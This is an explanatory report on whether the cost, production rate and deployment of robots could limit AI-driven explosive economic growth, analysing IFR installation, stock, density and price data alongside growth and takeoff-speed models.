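# Robot costs and deployment rates as a limit on AI-driven economic growth

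## Why does the supply of robots matter for growth from AI?

The supply of robots is one possible limit on how fast artificial intelligence (AI) could make the world economy grow. Some economists and AI researchers expect AI that can do most human work to raise growth tenfold or more. But much of that work consists of lifting, fitting, carrying or cleaning things, which a computer program can't do without a machine. A company can copy a program onto more computers almost at once, but factory workers have to assemble each robot from motors, gears and sensors, a buyer has to pay for it, and technicians have to set it up where it will work. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) consider a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual tasks within a few years. They conclude that production would take time to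 catch up even if robots gained this ability overnight.

### Robots and the work they do

Most robot statistics come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, which adapts its definitions from those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). IFR's *Industrial Robots* defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled manipulator that can be reprogrammed for many purposes, moves in three or more axes, and automates work in an industrial setting. An axis is one independent direction of movement, such as the bend of an elbow. A familiar example is the arm that welds car bodies on an assembly line. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that about 5 million industrial robots were at work at the end of 2025.

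A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment. Robot vacuum cleaners are the most familiar example, but wheeled carriers without arms also count, even on a factory floor. IFR's *World Robotics* divides service robots into consumer robots, which anyone can set up and run, and professional robots, such as delivery robots, which need a trained operator.

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people. IFR says the aim is a general-purpose machine that can do many tasks in places built for people, where stairs, shelves and door handles already suit a human frame. One example would be a two-legged robot that carries boxes through an ordinary warehouse. Tesla's Optimus is among the best-known models. Few humanoids do paid work yet. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reprints an IFR press release, gives sales of about 7,000 in 2025,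 while Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000. The IFR figure covers only machines taller than 140 cm that are meant for commercial use. Denain and Rivière think most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing, so the IFR's narrower count probably explains much of the gap.

These categories fit the question of economic growth rather loosely. IFR leaves out military robots, most drones and driverless passenger vehicles, although driverless taxis do physical work. If a wheeled platform carries a robot arm, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot, so one machine appears in both sets of statistics. Unit counts are also a poor guide to how much work robots do, because a robot vacuum cleaner and a welding arm each count as one unit. Consumers bought some 34 million robots in 2025, while factories installed a little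 over 600,000.

A cognitive task is one that a person could do entirely on a computer, such as bookkeeping, while a physical task requires moving or handling things, as bricklaying does. Most jobs mix the two. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses a wider definition, which counts anything the brain does as cognitive, even on a building site. When a plumber looks at a leak, listens to the pipe, picks a repair and decides from second to second how to move, all of that is cognitive on this definition, and only the movement of the hands is physical. Better software might therefore provide the plumber's judgement, but it would still need a body to carry out the repair.

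### Growth rates and doubling times

Explosive growth means that gross world product, the total value of the goods and services that all countries produce in a year, grows by more than 30% a year. The threshold comes from Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a stricter definition, in which output in a given year must exceed 130% of the highest level in any earlier year. This excludes years in which the world economy grows quickly only because it is recovering from a disaster.

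Today's growth is about a tenth of that. The International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026 in its *World Economic Outlook, April 2026*. Its October forecast, covered in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), was the same.

Growth compounds, so doubling times show the difference better. If output grows at an annual rate *g*, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

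| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1,024 |

An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing 30% a year doubles in less than three. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) uses electrification as a comparison. Britain and the United States took about seventy years, from 1880 to 1950, to move their factories off steam and water power and to wire their homes. At ten times the speed, this would have taken seven years. Electrification meant putting cables and motors into millions of buildings, which gives some sense of the physical work that explosive growth implies.

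Standard growth models often predict explosive growth once AI can stand in for human workers. Davidson explains part of the reasoning with laptops. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would benefit most would raise output, and another billion would help somewhat less. After ten billion, a further billion would make hardly any difference, because there would be nobody left to use them. If AI systems could do anything on a laptop that a person can, the number of workers would no longer limit the value of extra laptops, because AI could operate them.

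However, the laptop is a convenient example. An AI system that can use a laptop still cannot use a spanner or a forklift, so the shortage of workers for those tools persists until there are robots to operate them. Davidson's own condition for explosive growth is that AI replaces people in most jobs, including running and upgrading factories.

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will increase growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe views ranging from that of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, to those of people who think growth above 30% a year is plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They found most objections to explosive growth weak or lacking in numbers, but they list physical bottlenecks in production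 among the open questions.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world or far exceeding what people can do. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", which concerns the AI systems themselves, from "impact takeoff", which concerns their effect on the world. One of its measures of capabilities takeoff is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. It measures impact takeoff by output, for instance the number of years that world economic growth takes to climb from 5% to 20% a year. Under a widely used definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, also based on output, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling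 means growth of about 19% a year.

AI capability and economic output can speed up at different times, partly because of the supply of robots. Suppose AI systems came to match people at every cognitive task within a year or two. Output might still rise slowly if regulation, caution or a shortage of equipment kept the systems from being of much use. Davidson gives the example of a house, which needs physical inputs that no amount of thinking can replace. In Davidson's model, increasing the number of human-level AI systems from 100 billion to a trillion could raise output by much less than a factor of two.

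Growth figures can also understate progress in AI. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which AI improves gradually but makes up so small a part of the economy that it barely affects total output until it is close to transforming the economy. Anyone watching only the growth figures would then see a sudden jump. Davidson gives a related warning that output lags behind capability, and that economic signs may appear only long after AI systems have become dangerous. Even if a shortage of robots held down growth for years, it would therefore be little reason for complacency about AI in general.

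### The argument in four steps

The case for treating robots as the limit runs as follows.

1. AI automates cognitive work. Software does the designing, planning, coding and paperwork, and companies can add more of it quickly.
2. Physical work becomes scarce. The economy has plenty of plans but no more hands than before, so the hands set the pace.
3. Robots must fill the gap. The human workforce cannot grow by anything like 30% a year, and only machines could.
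4. Robots arrive at the speed of factories. Companies have to build plants, train staff and find parts before they can produce robots in large numbers.

If all of this holds, world output cannot grow explosively for long until the supply of robot labour does too. Some of the steps are less certain than others. First, even purely cognitive AI work has physical limits, because every copy of a program needs computer chips to run on. Davidson expects chip supply to be the main bottleneck on how many AI systems people can run. So AI software can't be scaled up instantly either, though it can be scaled up much faster than robots.

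The argument might also overstate how scarce physical work will be. In the model behind the *Takeoff speeds report*, people whose tasks AI has taken over move to tasks that it cannot yet do, and in practice many of those would be manual. An accountant who retrains as an electrician adds to the supply of manual workers. AI could also raise the output of people already in such jobs, for example by diagnosing a fault before the plumber arrives. Both gains could be large, but the economy can make them only once, since the number of people able to change jobs is finite.

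The most serious doubt concerns how fast factories could produce robots, because robots can help to make more robots. An economy in which they did most of that work might expand its robot supply far faster than any industry has expanded before. Denain and Rivière mostly leave this possibility aside. They think it would eventually matter greatly, but only after many capable robots were already at work, and their estimates assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion.

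### Cost, production and work per robot

How much the supply of robots limits growth from AI depends on what a robot costs, how fast manufacturers can make robots, and how much work each robot does.

The cost of robots affects both whether anyone buys them and how much growth economic models predict from AI. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing power to match one human brain costs about $15,000 per worker. At that price, a simple model with no technical progress predicts growth above 30% a year if the economy saves and reinvests about 20% of its output. The estimate covers only computing. They acknowledge that robots might add to the cost, and mention industrial systems for jobs such as spot welding at around $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, the cost per worker would be $115,000, and 30% growth would require a saving rate of about 83% under the same formula. Erdil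 and Besiroglu treat 40% as a high rate that some East Asian countries have reached. The 83% figure is too pessimistic as a forecast, since many AI workers would need no robot and prices may fall substantially as production grows. But the calculation shows that including the cost of robots can change a model's prediction from explosive growth to much more ordinary growth.

The rate of production matters because the human workforce is so large. Denain and Rivière write that billions of people do physical work. If factories made ten million humanoids a year, roughly 600 times the 2025 output, and each did the work of one person, a year's production would add 1% to a workforce of just one billion. Adding 30% in a year would take 300 million robots.

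The number of robots needed depends heavily on how much work each one does. A robot that ran day and night at a person's pace could do the work of three or four people on ordinary shifts, so fewer would be needed. If it worked at a third of that pace or often broke down, the number would rise again. Each humanoid currently does little work. Most of their applications are still specialised, according to LiveNews.co.nz, and many need a person to steer the robot remotely. A remotely steered robot adds little to the supply of labour, because a person still has to do the job.

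## How many robots are in use, and how fast has the number grown?

About five million industrial robots were in use at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed 603,000 new ones in 2025, up 11% from the previous year, according to *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026). The figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. The stock of robots is growing about three times as fast as the world economy, but far more slowly than the 30% a year that defines explosive growth.

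### How IFR counts robots

Most economists who study the effects of robots rely on IFR's database, which starts in 1993. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2021) stress in *Tracking the Rise of Robots* that IFR collects the data mainly to inform its own members about the market, and that academic use has always been secondary. Robot makers report how many robots they supplied, by country, industry and use. IFR members must report, while other companies can choose whether to, according to Müller (2025) in *World Robotics 2025*. IFR's statistical department uses figures from national associations to fill gaps and check the totals. Jurkat and colleagues put the database's coverage at more than 90% of the world market.

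Although IFR calls its figures installations, it also accepts figures for shipments. A robot shipped in November may sit for months with a system integrator, a firm that builds robots into complete production systems, before it does any work. The delay can move robots from one year's total to the next, but it should matter little over a decade.

The count treats every robot as one unit, whatever its size. Jurkat and colleagues note that many of the robots sold in recent years are small, so the number of robots may have grown faster than their combined lifting capacity. The count also covers only part of factory automation, because IFR leaves out most machines that can do only one job, such as equipment that places components on circuit boards.

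Growth calculated from 1993 mixes real growth with changes of definition, so figures from the past fifteen years or so are safer to use. IFR's *World Robotics 2017 Industrial Robots* (2017) lists several breaks in the series. Until 2000, Japan included single-purpose machines that other countries left out. Until 2003, the North American figures covered only members of the regional trade association. IFR also counted a large number of Soviet robots, but it revised that number downwards for years and stopped counting them in 2007 because it suspected that some had never entered operation. IFR began to include sales by Chinese makers only in 2013, so better coverage may explain part of China's early growth.

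### Growth in bursts

The yearly totals have risen in bursts, with flat periods in between. Müller (2025), in *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots*, gives installations for three regions, in thousands of robots:

| Year | Asia and Australia | Europe | The Americas | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 134 | 46 | 33 | 213 |
| 2015 | 161 | 50 | 38 | 249 |
| 2016 | 200 | 56 | 41 | 297 |
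| 2017 | 280 | 67 | 46 | 393 |
| 2018 | 284 | 76 | 55 | 415 |
| 2019 | 255 | 74 | 47 | 376 |
| 2020 | 274 | 66 | 39 | 379 |
| 2021 | 385 | 82 | 52 | 519 |
| 2022 | 404 | 85 | 56 | 545 |
| 2023 | 382 | 92 | 55 | 529 |
| 2024 | 402 | 85 | 50 | 537 |

The sums are slightly lower than IFR's world totals, probably because IFR does not know where some robots ended up. The world total for 2015, for example, was 254,000.

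Annual robot installations nearly doubled between 2014 and 2018, then fell and stayed down for two years. They rose 31% in 2021 according to IFR's *World Robotics Report* (2022), and somewhat more on the revised figures. Growth then stalled, with factories installing 552,946 robots in 2022, 541,302 in 2023 and 542,076 in 2024. Installations rose 11% in 2025, which left them only 9% higher than in 2022. That is growth of 2.9% a year, slightly slower than the world economy.

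Part of the reason is that a few industries buy most of the robots. Electronics makers bought 24% of the 2024 total, the car industry 23%, and metal and machinery firms 16%. Food and drink companies, which employ many people, bought about 4%. Because the car industry's share is so large, delays to new car production lines reduce the world total. In 2024 the car industry bought 7% fewer robots, partly because weak sales of electric cars reduced its need for new capacity, and growth in other industries only just made up for the drop.

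### China and everyone else

Annual robot installations grew by about 61,000 worldwide in 2025, and China accounted for about 59,000 of that increase. Its factories installed 354,000 robots, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total. Installations outside China rose from roughly 247,000 to 249,000.

Although the total was flat, there were large increases in some countries and large decreases in others. Installations in Japan fell by 19% to 36,219, and the United States overtook it to become the second-largest market with almost 38,500, up 12%. Germany installed fewer than 25,000, down 8%, and installations in the European Union as a whole fell by 11%. South Korea has installed around 31,000 robots a year since 2019. India's market grew by 15% but is still small, at almost 10,500 robots.

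Demand within China also varied by industry. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) lists 96,400 robots for electronics, 78,900 for the car industry (up 38%) and 78,700 for metal and machinery (up 44%). According to Popa, food and drink companies installed 37% fewer robots after an 86% rise the year before, and textile installations fell 92%. Chinese makers supplied 55% of the robots, although foreign suppliers grew faster in 2025. IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits a national robotics strategy that China began ten years ago.

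China is the best available example of how fast a large economy can add robots. Müller reports that China's robot stock grew by 21% a year from 2019 to 2024, a rate that doubles the stock every 3.6 years. In 2024 it passed two million, or 43% of the world's robots. The world's stock grew by 11% a year over the same period, which implies growth of only about 6% a year outside China, or a doubling time of around twelve years. However, IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5 to 10% a year until 2029.

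### The 12-year rule

IFR estimates the number of robots at work in the world's factories, since nobody counts them. It assumes that each robot works for exactly 12 years, so the stock at the end of 2024 is the sum of installations from 2013 to 2024. The exception is Japan, whose robot association calculates its own figure.

Past installations provide a check on IFR's published figures. Installations minus the rise in the stock gives the number of robots that IFR assumes have retired, which should match installations 12 years earlier. The *Foreword* to IFR's 2025 yearbook (Scheuter, 2025) gives a stock of 4,663,773 robots at the end of 2024, up 8.9%, or about 381,000, from a year earlier. Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, so about 161,000 must have retired, and these would be the robots installed in 2012. That is close to the 166,000 installations that Robohub's *2011 industrial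 and service robotics statistics* (2012) gives for 2011. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 183,000 retirements, which should match installations in 2013. This estimate is rougher because IFR rounded the rise in the stock to 9%, but it falls between the 161,000 estimated for 2012 and the roughly 213,000 installed in 2014.

The arithmetic shows that IFR applies its 12-year rule consistently, but the rule itself could be wrong. A pilot study among robot makers in 2000 suggested an average life closer to 15 years. If that were true today, the stock would be about 5.6 million instead of 5.1 million. But Müller expects the cheap robots that have become popular in recent years to last less than five years. If every robot lasted five years, only about 2.8 million would be at work. This is an extreme case, since cheap models make up only part of the total, but as their share grows, the official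 stock could become too high. Müller writes that observing the real stock is not feasible for now, so IFR will keep the rule.

Many economists would also object to the assumption that every robot is retired at age 12, because they usually assume that equipment loses a constant share of its value each year. Jurkat and colleagues calculated the loss rate that IFR's method implies for the world stock, and found an average of about 7% a year between 1993 and 2019. In 2024 it was just under 4%. The rate was lower because the robots that reached age 12 in 2024 came from a time when factories installed less than a third as many a year as they do now, not because robots had become more durable.

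The stock has grown faster so far because few old robots needed replacing, but the large numbers installed from 2017 onwards will start to reach the age of 12 in 2029. IFR expects 806,000 installations that year, while about 393,000 robots from 2017 would retire, so nearly half of the new robots would only replace old ones. If installations rise steadily from 655,000 in 2026 to the 2029 forecast, the stock would reach about 6.8 million at the end of 2029, and its growth would slow to between 6% and 7% a year.

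The number of robots in use is no longer growing faster each year. It has risen by roughly 400,000 a year since 2021, which looks more like linear than exponential growth. The total was about 3.5 million at the end of 2021, and I-Connect007's *Global Robotics Race* gives 3.9 million for 2022. Over the next three years it reached about 4.3 million, 4.7 million and 5.1 million.

### Doubling times

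The table converts these growth rates into doubling times, with explosive growth at the bottom for comparison. The 14% figure is based on about 424,000 installations in 2018, a number derived from IFR's statement that the 2021 total was 22% higher.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| World installations | 2011–2018 | 14% | 5 |
| World installations | 2018–2025 | 5% | 14 |
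| World installations, IFR forecast | 2025–2029 | 7.5% | 10 |
| World stock | 2019–2024 | 11% | 7 |
| World stock | 2025 | 9% | 8 |
| World stock, if the forecast holds | 2029 | 6–7% | 11 |
| China's stock | 2019–2024 | 21% | 4 |
| Stock outside China | 2019–2024 | 6% | 12 |
| Explosive growth | | 30% | 2.6 |

Even China's stock grew by less than 30% a year, although China started from a much smaller base than the world has today. These rates do not show how fast robot numbers could grow, because companies bought only as many robots as they could use profitably, and demand could rise sharply if AI made robots useful for many more tasks. But the figures show that the industry did not have to sustain growth of 30% a year during this period. It grew that fast in single years, such as 2017 and 2021, and a flat period soon followed.

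### Robots per worker

Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, allows fairer comparisons between large and small countries. IFR puts the world average for 2025 at 152. South Korea has the highest density, at 1,066, followed by Singapore at 873 and Germany at 469.

Readers who compare these figures with older ones will run into a problem, because IFR changed its employment data. The effect is largest for China:

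| Year and basis | World | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, old basis | 162 | 470 | 1,012 |
| 2024, old basis | 177 | 567 | 1,220 |
| 2024, new basis | 132 | 166 | 1,220 |
| 2025, new basis | 152 | 193 | 1,066 |

In IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), China ranked third in the world, ahead of Germany and Japan. Scheuter's figures for 2024 put its density higher still, at 567 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* then gave 166 for the same year and moved China down to 22nd place, citing updated labour market data from China's statistics bureau. The number of robots had not fallen. With two million robots, a density of 567 implies about 36 million manufacturing workers, while 166 implies about 122 million, so the old basis must have left out most of China's factory workers. The same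 calculation for the world adds about 90 million workers, so the Chinese revision explains nearly all of the fall in the world average from 177 to 132.

The newest figures may contain further revisions. South Korea's density fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in a year when it installed 30,000 robots. A real fall of that size would have required the country to retire about 80,000 of its roughly 390,000 robots in a single year or increase its manufacturing workforce by a seventh, so a change in the employment data is far more likely. The world average rose by 15% while the stock of robots rose by 9%, so part of that increase may also come from revised data. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, which carries IFR's November release in Spanish, explains that the latest Chinese figure uses employment data from the National Economic Census. On this basis, China's density rose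 by 147% between 2020 and 2025, to 193.

The revised figures leave more room for growth in robot use. On the old figures, China had already overtaken Germany in robots per manufacturing worker, and its boom might have been close to its end. On the new ones, China would need about 2.4 times as many robots to match Germany. For the whole world to match South Korea, factories would need some 35 million robots, seven times today's number. Growing at 9% a year, the stock would take about 23 years to reach that level, and there would still be only about one robot for every nine manufacturing workers.

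### Service robots

Service robots have grown faster than industrial ones. Companies and other professional users bought almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24%. Nearly half of these, 117,000, were for transport and logistics, which mostly means carrying goods around warehouses, factories and hospitals. Sales had grown only 9% the year before, so 2025 may have been an unusually good year. Sales of medical robots, which IFR reports separately, rose 91% in 2024 to almost 16,700.

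Consumers bought about 34 million robots in 2025, more than a hundred times the number of professional service robots, but these add little to the labour available to companies. They may save households some time, but most of that saving would not appear in statistics on economic output, which exclude unpaid housework.

According to Robohub, 16,408 professional robots and 2.5 million personal and domestic robots were sold in 2011. Over the following 14 years, annual sales grew about fifteenfold for professional robots and about fourteenfold for consumer robots. Both grew by around 20% a year, doubling in less than four years. The comparison is imperfect because about a third of the professional robots sold in 2011 were for defence, which IFR now leaves out, so like-for-like growth in professional robots was probably even faster.

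Logistics robots may be the best sign so far of what cheaper and more capable software can do for physical work. Wheeled carriers are mechanically simple, and their work depends more on navigating busy buildings than on strength or dexterity. But a quarter of a million machines a year is still very few compared with the human workforce.

### How good have IFR's forecasts been?

IFR bases its forecasts on economic conditions, technical progress and the opinions of leading robot makers, large users and national associations. Of the few forecasts that are easy to check, some were too high and others too low, though one might expect them to be too optimistic because many of the contributors sell robots.

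In 2012, IFR forecast that 181,000 robots would be installed that year. The retirement arithmetic implies that factories installed about 161,000, so the forecast was roughly 12% too high, even though the year was two-thirds over when it came out. Robohub's summary of the same report also predicted double-digit growth for years to come. This held on average until 2018, when the industry was growing about 14% a year, but growth has since averaged only about 5%.

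More recently, IFR's forecast was too low. In 2025 Müller forecast growth of 6%, to 575,000 installations, but the result was 603,000. China accounted for almost all of the difference. Müller considered growth of around 10% achievable there, but installations rose by 20%. If they had risen by 10%, the world total would have been about 574,000. Müller was right that installations would fall in Europe and that Japan and South Korea would not add to growth. Müller expected North American installations to stay at around 43,500, with a shift from Canada and Mexico towards the United States because of tariffs. Instead they rose to almost 48,000, with an increase in Canada too.

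One strong year has already raised IFR's forecasts. In 2025 it expected installations to pass 700,000 by 2028, while its 2026 forecasts imply about 750,000 for that year. The new forecast of 806,000 in 2029 implies growth of 7.5% a year from 2025, slower than the 9% a year of the past decade but much faster than the 2.9% a year since 2022. IFR expects advances in AI and machine vision to widen the range of jobs that robots can do, and easier programming to cut the cost of setting them up. Even so, it forecasts growth no faster than the long-term trend. Its method would probably miss a sudden leap in what robots can do, just as its 2025 forecast missed the jump in the growth of China's installations from 7% to 20% that year.

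## How much have robot prices fallen?

Companies might install robots much faster than IFR expects if robots became a lot cheaper, and prices have already fallen a long way. The average industrial robot in North America cost about $112,000 in 1990 and $53,000 in 2019. After inflation, the price fell by about three quarters, mostly before 2005. The world average was lower, at about $31,000 in 2024, partly because buyers elsewhere choose different robots.

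### Average prices since 1990

Jurkat and colleagues compiled the longest available record of robot prices from IFR's yearbooks, some of which exist only on paper in an archive in Frankfurt. They use the average unit price, the total value of the robots sold divided by the number sold. This price excludes software, tooling and other equipment, and IFR estimates that the robot accounts for only about a third of the cost of a complete system.

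The table gives average unit prices in thousands of US dollars, before any adjustment for inflation.

| Market | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 112 | 90 | 79 | 60 | 62 | 57 | 53 |
| Germany | 99 | 79 | 49 | 63 | 58 | 60 | 50 |
| Britain | 86 | 68 | 54 | 46 | 38 | 50 | – |
| South Korea | – | 56 | 28 | 27 | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| China | – | – | – | – | 45 | 45 | 32 |

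In North America, the price fell by about 4% a year until 2005 and by less than 1% a year after that. A German robot cost about the same in 2019 as in 2000. In China, the price rose from $51,000 in 2007, when the series begins, to $64,000 in 2009, then fell by half over the next ten years. The Chinese prices are less certain than the others because IFR estimates the value of sales there, while national robot associations report it elsewhere.

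US consumer prices nearly doubled between 1990 and 2019, so robot prices fell much more in real terms. The next table uses the US consumer price index to convert the prices into 2024 dollars.

| Market | Period | Price at start | Price at end | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1990–2005 | $269,000 | $96,000 | −6.6% |
| North America | 2005–2019 | $96,000 | $65,000 | −2.8% |
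| Germany | 1990–2005 | $238,000 | $102,000 | −5.5% |
| Germany | 2005–2019 | $102,000 | $61,000 | −3.6% |
| China | 2007–2019 | $78,000 | $39,000 | −5.5% |

### Adjusting for quality

A robot from 2005 could do more than one from 1990, so average prices understate how much cheaper robots became. IFR tried to correct for this with two price indices covering 1990 to 2005, one of which adjusts for quality. Five multinational robot makers gave IFR the list prices of two clearly defined models each year, along with details of their electronics and mechanics.

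IFR published both indices at current exchange rates for six countries, and also at fixed 1990 rates. The fixed-rate version is the better guide to prices in general, because about 90% of robot makers came from Europe and Japan and the dollar's ups and downs changed what their robots cost in dollars. These are the fixed-rate figures, with 1990 set to 100:

| Year | Without quality adjustment | With quality adjustment |
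|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100 | 100 |
| 1993 | 73.8 | 53.8 |
| 1996 | 66.3 | 40.5 |
| 1999 | 59.3 | 28.0 |
| 2002 | 53.4 | 25.4 |
| 2005 | 53.5 | 22.1 |

Without adjusting for quality, the price of robots fell by a little under half in 15 years. With the adjustment, it fell by almost four fifths, or about 9.6% a year. US consumer prices rose by about 49% over the same period, so the quality-adjusted price fell by about 85% in real terms.

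To make the adjustment, IFR treated a robot as three components and gave each a share of the price. The control unit, which is usually a computer, counted for 20%. Mechanical parts that improve over time, such as arms, drives and sensors, counted for 40%, and parts that hardly change, such as casings and steel structures, made up the other 40%. For the control unit, IFR used the US producer price index for computers. For the improving mechanical parts, it tracked four measures of performance:

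- how accurately the robot returns to the same point (30%)
- the combined speed of its six axes (30%)
- the heaviest load it can handle (20%)
- its maximum reach (20%)

IFR assumed that costs rise in proportion to improvements in these measures. This let it estimate how much more a robot with 2005 features would have cost in each earlier year, and add that amount to the actual price for that year.

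Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and a later model costs $45,000, which is 10% less. The later model is 50% faster and 20% more accurate, lifts 10% more and has the same reach. These improvements average 23% with IFR's weights. Since the improving parts count for 40% of the price, IFR would raise the earlier price by about 9%, to $54,600. The quality-adjusted price has therefore fallen by about 18%, before any allowance for better computing.

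The computing part probably had a very large effect. From 1990 to 1999, the two indices imply that a robot of 1999 quality would have cost about 2.1 times as much in 1990 as the robots sold then. If mechanical improvements alone explained this, speed, accuracy, load and reach would have had to improve almost fourfold on average in nine years. That seems far too much, so falling computer prices must explain a good part of the difference. But a controller with ten times the computing power does not weld ten times as many car bodies, so the quality-adjusted index probably overstates how much cheaper robot work became. On the other hand, the method leaves out some improvements buyers care about, including reliability and ease of programming.

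The quality-adjusted price fell by about 13% a year until 1999, but by only 4% a year from 1999 to 2005. Part of the slowdown may come from the data, since the IFR joined two surveys, one for 1990 to 1999 and one for 2001 to 2005.

The series ends in 2005 because compiling it took a lot of work and raised compliance problems. IFR's members compete with one another, so it has to follow antitrust rules when handling their data. Since 2015, it has published a country's figures only where they combine data from at least four companies. A price survey of five firms would break that rule if two dropped out.

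Quality has surely improved since 2005, but IFR no longer measures by how much. Between 1999 and 2005, the gap between the two indices widened by a little over 2% a year. If quality kept improving at that rate, the quality-adjusted price in North America fell by about 3% a year between 2005 and 2019, before adjusting for inflation, compared with less than 1% a year without the quality adjustment.

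### Why average prices can mislead

Exchange rates can make robots look more expensive even when their makers have not raised prices. The average German robot cost $46,500 in 2001 and $64,500 in 2004, an increase of 39%. The euro also rose by about 39% against the dollar, so the price in euros barely changed. Over the same period, IFR's unadjusted index for the United States rose by 36% at current exchange rates but fell by 5% at fixed rates.

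Average prices also fall when buyers switch to smaller robots. In ABI Research's *Collaborative Robot Average Selling Prices by Payload* (2024), arms that can lift 20 kg or more cost over twice as much as those that lift less than 5 kg. If light arms cost $20,000, heavy ones cost $40,000, and each make up half of sales, the average price is $30,000. If light arms grow to 80% of sales, the average falls to $24,000, although neither kind has become cheaper. A larger share of small robots may explain why South Korean robots cost less than half as much as North American ones in 2019. Electronics firms are the largest buyers of robots in South Korea, according to Müller, and many of the robots they need are probably small.

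The shift to smaller robots seems to have had little effect on average prices before 2005. By that year, the average price in North America had fallen to 53.5% of its 1990 level. IFR's unadjusted index, which followed defined models and so should not change when buyers choose smaller robots, had fallen to the same level. Average prices fell to about 54% in Britain and France, but only to 64% in Germany. Robots have become smaller more recently, so some of the later fall in average prices may reflect that change rather than lower prices for robots of a given size.

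Some of the data are hard to believe. Italy's average price nearly tripled, from $63,000 in 2000 to $173,000 in 2008, while French and American prices changed much less. The rise seems more likely to reflect a change in what the sales figures covered than a real increase in robot prices. South Korea's average price fell from $44,000 to $19,000 in 1997 and was back at $41,000 a year later.

Trade statistics are a partial check on IFR's prices. Jurkat and colleagues calculated average import prices from Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database, and found that Italy's prices changed smoothly, without the jump in IFR's data. Import prices were lower than IFR's in every country they compared except South Korea, perhaps because countries imported smaller robots. For the United States, both sources show a similar downward trend. But Comtrade leaves out robots made and used in the same country,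 and its counts can be very wrong. It records Malaysia importing almost 438,000 robots in 2015, when factories worldwide installed 254,000.

### The world price in 2024

In January 2026, IFR's *Press Releases* put the value of the world's robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, without naming the year. It must be 2024, because IFR did not release its 2025 figures until September 2026, and the market-value section of Müller's 2025 yearbook covers 2019 to 2024. Factories installed 542,076 robots in 2024, which gives an average of about $30,800 per robot. Dividing by the 603,000 robots installed in 2025 would have given $27,700, about a tenth too low.

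IFR's *World Robotics Industrial Robots* estimates the world sales value from the values it calculates for China, the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea. These countries bought 80% of all robots in 2024, so the estimate covers most of the market directly.

IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) valued 2018 installations at $16.5 billion, excluding software and peripherals. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2025* also gave $16.5 billion in January 2025, when 2023 was the latest year with complete data.

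| Year | Market value | Robots installed | Average price | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $16.5 billion | 422,271 | $39,100 | $48,800 |
| 2023 | $16.5 billion | 541,302 | $30,500 | $31,400 |
| 2024 | $16.7 billion | 542,076 | $30,800 | $30,800 |

The average price fell by 21% in six years, or by 37% after inflation. That is about 7% a year in real terms, faster than the North American price fell between 2005 and 2019. However, the 2018 figure may be too high. IFR described the $16.5 billion for 2023 as an all-time high, although it had published the same number for 2018. It may have since revised the 2018 figure downwards, or the two totals may differ by an amount too small to appear after rounding.

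China's growing share of sales explains part of the fall, because robots there cost less than the world average. In Jurkat and colleagues' data, China installed no more than about 156,000 robots in any year up to 2019, so its share of the world total in 2018 was at most 37%. By 2024 it was 54%. In 2018 the average Chinese robot cost about $35,200, which implies an average of about $41,400 elsewhere. If those two prices had stayed the same, the shift to China would have lowered the world average by about $1,000, or an eighth of the actual fall. But China's price varies a lot from year to year, and with its 2017 price of $28,800, the shift would explain about a third. Either way, most of the fall came from cheaper or smaller robots within countries.

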